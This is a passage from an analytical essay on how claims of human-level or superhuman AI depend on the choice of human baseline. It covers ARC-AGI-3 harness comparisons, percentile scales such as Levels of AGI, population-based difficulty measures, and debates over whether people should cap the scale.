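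The 62.7% is harder to interpret because very different systems could get it. A system would score about 63% if it completed every game with 26% more actions than the human baseline, or if it matched the baseline in 63% of the games and made no progress in the rest.

Comparing scores from different harnesses exaggerates progress. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many people compared Astra's 99.9%, from the Provider Adapter, with the 7.8% that OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored on the Standard harness. On the Standard harness alone, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement. OpenAI had already argued for its own settings in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, told reporters that different settings for different companies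 create "a potential parity issue". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he considers this acceptable if companies clearly report the settings and the cost.

The Standard harness is the better choice for comparing models, but the choice is less clear when comparing a model with people. Participants kept their ordinary memory throughout a game and didn't have to condense everything they had learned into notes, so the Provider Adapter may be closer to their conditions. However, tools that let a model write and run programs give it help that participants lacked. Astra wrote its own maze-solving software when ARC Prize tried it with such tools, while the participants didn't even have scratch paper.

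More recent models have also reached the top of the scale. In November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed 100.00% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2, 99.09% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The list has a single column for ARC-AGI-3 and doesn't separate the two harnesses, so these figures can't be compared directly with Astra's 62.7%. Other models on the list scored far lower, including a DeepSeek model at 5.81% and Meta's Muse Spark Open at 0.42%, both from October.

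### Percentile levels and population samples

A shared scale of human performance would make claims from different tests easier to compare. Morris and colleagues proposed a six-level scale in 2023.

| Level | Name | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No AI | – |
| 1 | Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
| 2 | Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3 | Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
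| 4 | Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults |
| 5 | Superhuman | Better than 100% of people |

"Levels of AGI" (2023) rates *narrow* systems, which do one kind of task, separately from *general* ones, which must reach a given level on most cognitive tasks. It places the chess program Stockfish at the superhuman level for narrow systems and ChatGPT at the emerging level for general ones. It places Deep Blue only at "Virtuoso", although Deep Blue had beaten the world chess champion.

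On this scale, a system that just reaches 100% on ARC-AGI-3 is "Competent" at these games, because it matches the median of the people who completed a level, who count here as the skilled adults. If the skilled adults for the bar exam are the people who passed, GPT-4 was close to "Competent" and below "Expert".

The top level is the hardest to verify, because nobody can show from a sample that a system beats everybody. Burnell and colleagues avoid the word "superhuman" in their proposal for reporting percentiles on ten mental faculties. They say a system below the median on even one faculty is likely to struggle with some real tasks. They want further scrutiny before anyone draws conclusions about a system that reaches the 99th percentile on all ten, because even a very representative sample probably misses part of the human range.

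Their sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education would get the same instructions and tool access as the systems, and the tasks would be secret and independently checked. This would prevent several of the problems above, including using a single tester to represent humanity and choosing a group with unusually low scores after seeing the results.

The same sample would be a poor choice for specialised work. Few adults with a secondary education know much law, so GPT-4's bar exam score would have put it near the top of such a sample, well above the 90th percentile that Martínez criticised. Burnell and colleagues designed their sample for basic faculties such as memory and attention, and say that a company deploying a system for a particular job must also test it on that job.

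Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, use the whole world population. They rate the difficulty of a question by the share p of all people who would answer it correctly:

difficulty = −log(p).

On a base-10 logarithmic scale, a question that one person in ten can answer has difficulty 1, and a question that one in a thousand can answer has difficulty 3. Each ability has its own scale, so a model can be at level 4 in knowledge but only level 2 in some kind of reasoning. Romero and colleagues find that current models rank higher in knowledge than in other abilities when compared with people.

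Nobody has tested a random sample of the world's population, so the method starts with people who took tests such as PISA, an international school assessment, and asks a language model to estimate how everybody else would do, given differences in age, schooling, health and language. In checks, the model estimated a whole sample's results from those of one subgroup, and the best version of the method had low errors. These checks are useful evidence, but they cover only people who took the tests. An estimate for an elderly farmer who left school at ten relies on the language model's general knowledge, with no results to compare it with.

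### Choosing a favourable human

In 2026, *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* objected that claims of AGI often leave "human" undefined, which lets the claimant quietly choose a reference group that is easy to beat. The paper used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test the claim that current systems are already AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Of the five kinds of definition it applied, only the one based on task performance supported the claim.

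The paper proposes recording who wrote the standard, who benefits if a system meets it, who certifies the result and who can change the rules. It adds that having an interest in the result does not make a claim false. OpenAI's bar exam percentile shows why such a record would help. The company reported a figure based on an unusually weak group of test takers. Readers could not tell this from the words "top 10% of test takers", so the figure could mislead them even if the error was not deliberate.

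The best reply is that this is a reason to specify the human reference rather than abandon it. A developer can name the population before running the test and publish the raw score, so that others can compare it with a different group. Martínez could correct GPT-4's percentile because both its score and data on human test takers were public.

*Definitional alignment* itself presents another defence of loose comparisons, that further conditions look like "metaphysics obstructing an obvious practical fact" if a system does expert-quality work across many paid jobs. This argument is somewhat convincing for an employer who has tried the system on the job. But "expert-quality" is also a comparison with people, so someone still has to specify which experts and what work.

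Specifying the reference solves only part of the problem. Mnih and colleagues described their tester's practice, playing time and scores precisely, but readers still took "human-level" to mean more than it did. A clearly described standard can also be far too easy, as the reference decisions in the fairness experiment were. Researchers who claim human-level or superhuman performance therefore also have to explain why the people they chose suit the claim, or give results for several groups, as Martínez did.

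### When people are no longer the limit

Another objection is that people are the wrong standard for very capable systems, however carefully researchers choose which people to use. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, accept that human performance is useful early in a system's development. They argue that relying on it later restricts tests to things people can do and makes human limits look like natural ones. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best chess player in history, who is good only by human standards because a modern program beats him easily.

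Goldfeder and colleagues would measure how quickly a system learns new tasks, including useful tasks that no person can do, partly because they think human intelligence is specialised, not general. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, disagrees, arguing that a brain could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real people have little of any of these. The dispute affects whether human intelligence should be called "general", but a human baseline can be useful even if people are highly specialised.

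*AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) also criticises making human performance the main yardstick, on the grounds that it directs research towards systems that replace people. It says this approach has helped the field progress but has serious limitations and dangers.

Romero and colleagues give the best reply, which is that people need comparisons with humans to judge when AI could take over a job and what risks it brings. Policymakers and the public already have a sense of what humans can do, whereas ranking AI systems against one another gives a standard that shifts with every new release. They also point out that familiar reference points are normal in measurement. For example, the freezing and boiling points of water define a temperature scale that also works for much hotter and colder things.

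Goldfeder and colleagues also need human baselines. Their goal is a system that can learn to exceed people at any task people can do, and checking this requires knowing how well people do it. ARC-AGI-3 combines the two approaches by measuring how efficiently a system learns and comparing the result with people's.

The objection is much stronger against using human performance as the top of the scale. If the limit is 115%, the ARC-AGI-3 formula gives a system no further credit on a level once it uses about 7% fewer actions than the baseline. A system that needs half as many actions as people and one that needs a tenth as many can both score 100%, although the raw number of actions would distinguish them. Chess ratings have no ceiling, so they can measure how far Stockfish is above Carlsen and how far one program is above another.

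Even a scale calibrated to the whole world population has an upper limit. At difficulty 5 on the base-10 scale, only one person in 100,000 can answer a question, so a study of a few thousand people will usually include no one who can. With about eight billion people in the world, a question that exactly one person can answer has a difficulty of about 9.9. Human results can't show which of two questions beyond that level is harder.
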